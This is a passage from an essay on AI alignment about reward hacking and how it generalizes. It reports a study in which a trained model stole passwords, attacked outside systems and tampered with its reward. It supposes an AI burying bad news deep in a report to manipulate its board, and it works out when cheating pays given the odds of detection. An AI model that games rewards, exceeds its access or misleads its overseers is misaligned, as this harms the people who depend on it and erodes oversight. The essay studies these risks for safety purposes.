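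The learner is also part of the problem, because it can extend the cheating it learns from faulty rewards to much more serious acts. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's training environments that they knew to be exploitable. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks in their simulations. Afterwards, it stole passwords and attacked outside systems to get an answer key, and was willing to tamper with its own reward.

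The missing teacher matters again when developers try to correct this with penalties. Suppose an AI gains 1 point if it cheats unnoticed and loses 9 if it is caught. On average, it then gains from cheating whenever the chance of detection is below 10 per cent. Engineers may catch far more than 10 per cent of the cheating in schedules and far less in a thirty-year redesign, so the same penalty could discourage cheating on schedules but leave well-hidden cheating on the redesign worthwhile.

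Developers have made progress on cheating that people can detect. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that, in a 25-scenario test by the security company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1 per cent of the time. Even at those rates, the chance of cheating at least once in 100 similar and independent opportunities would be about 55 per cent for Astra and 98 per cent for Fable.

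It is unclear how far score-seeking spreads beyond graded tasks. The model that Qi and colleagues trained appeared aligned when there was no clear grader. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* finds this tentatively reassuring, since it suggests that bad lessons from graded tasks may stay confined to those tasks. According to thezvi, Christiano expects models to carry their desire for high scores into the real world. Thezvi replies that an AI might also take its reward and have no interest in further control.

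To the grid company's AI, a board meeting may look a lot like a graded task. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggests that models treat people less like automatic graders, which they can hack, than like graders with loose criteria, which they can only flatter or manipulate. An AI that saw the board this way would have no reason to break into anything, because it could put the bad news on page 900 of a long report.

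### Words and substance

Part of the dispute is about labels. A failure is called outer if the AI cheats because training rewarded cheating, and inner if it cheats where the training signal would have punished it. A single incident can involve both, and arguing over the name won't prevent the next one. Hubinger has conceded that the terms rest on the wrong assumption that building an aligned model means finding an aligned training signal and a model that optimises it. Christiano calls them "useful intuitive handles" that don't divide the problem cleanly. *The alignment problems* proposes separating low-stakes from high-stakes decisions instead, because solutions to the two could combine into a solution to the whole problem.

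Other disagreements would change what researchers do.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Will values formed on work that people can judge carry over to work they can't? | Concentrate on early training and how it generalises | Keep developing debate, critics and other help for judges |
| Does score-seeking stay within graded tasks? | Repair the faulty tasks and keep graders out of real use | Also check models for score-seeking throughout training |
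| Can people undo a bad decision and retrain the AI? | Concentrate on a better training signal | Find strong evidence about the AI's aims before its first big decision |

The worst incidents of 2026 did not depend on a missing teacher, since people could tell that the actions were wrong. Repairing faulty training tasks is therefore an obvious place to start, and Anthropic tentatively credits better training environments with reducing biased reasoning in its newer models. But developers can repair only the faults they recognise. If the grid company's AI learned to cheat in ways that no engineer could detect, no teacher would be able to correct it.
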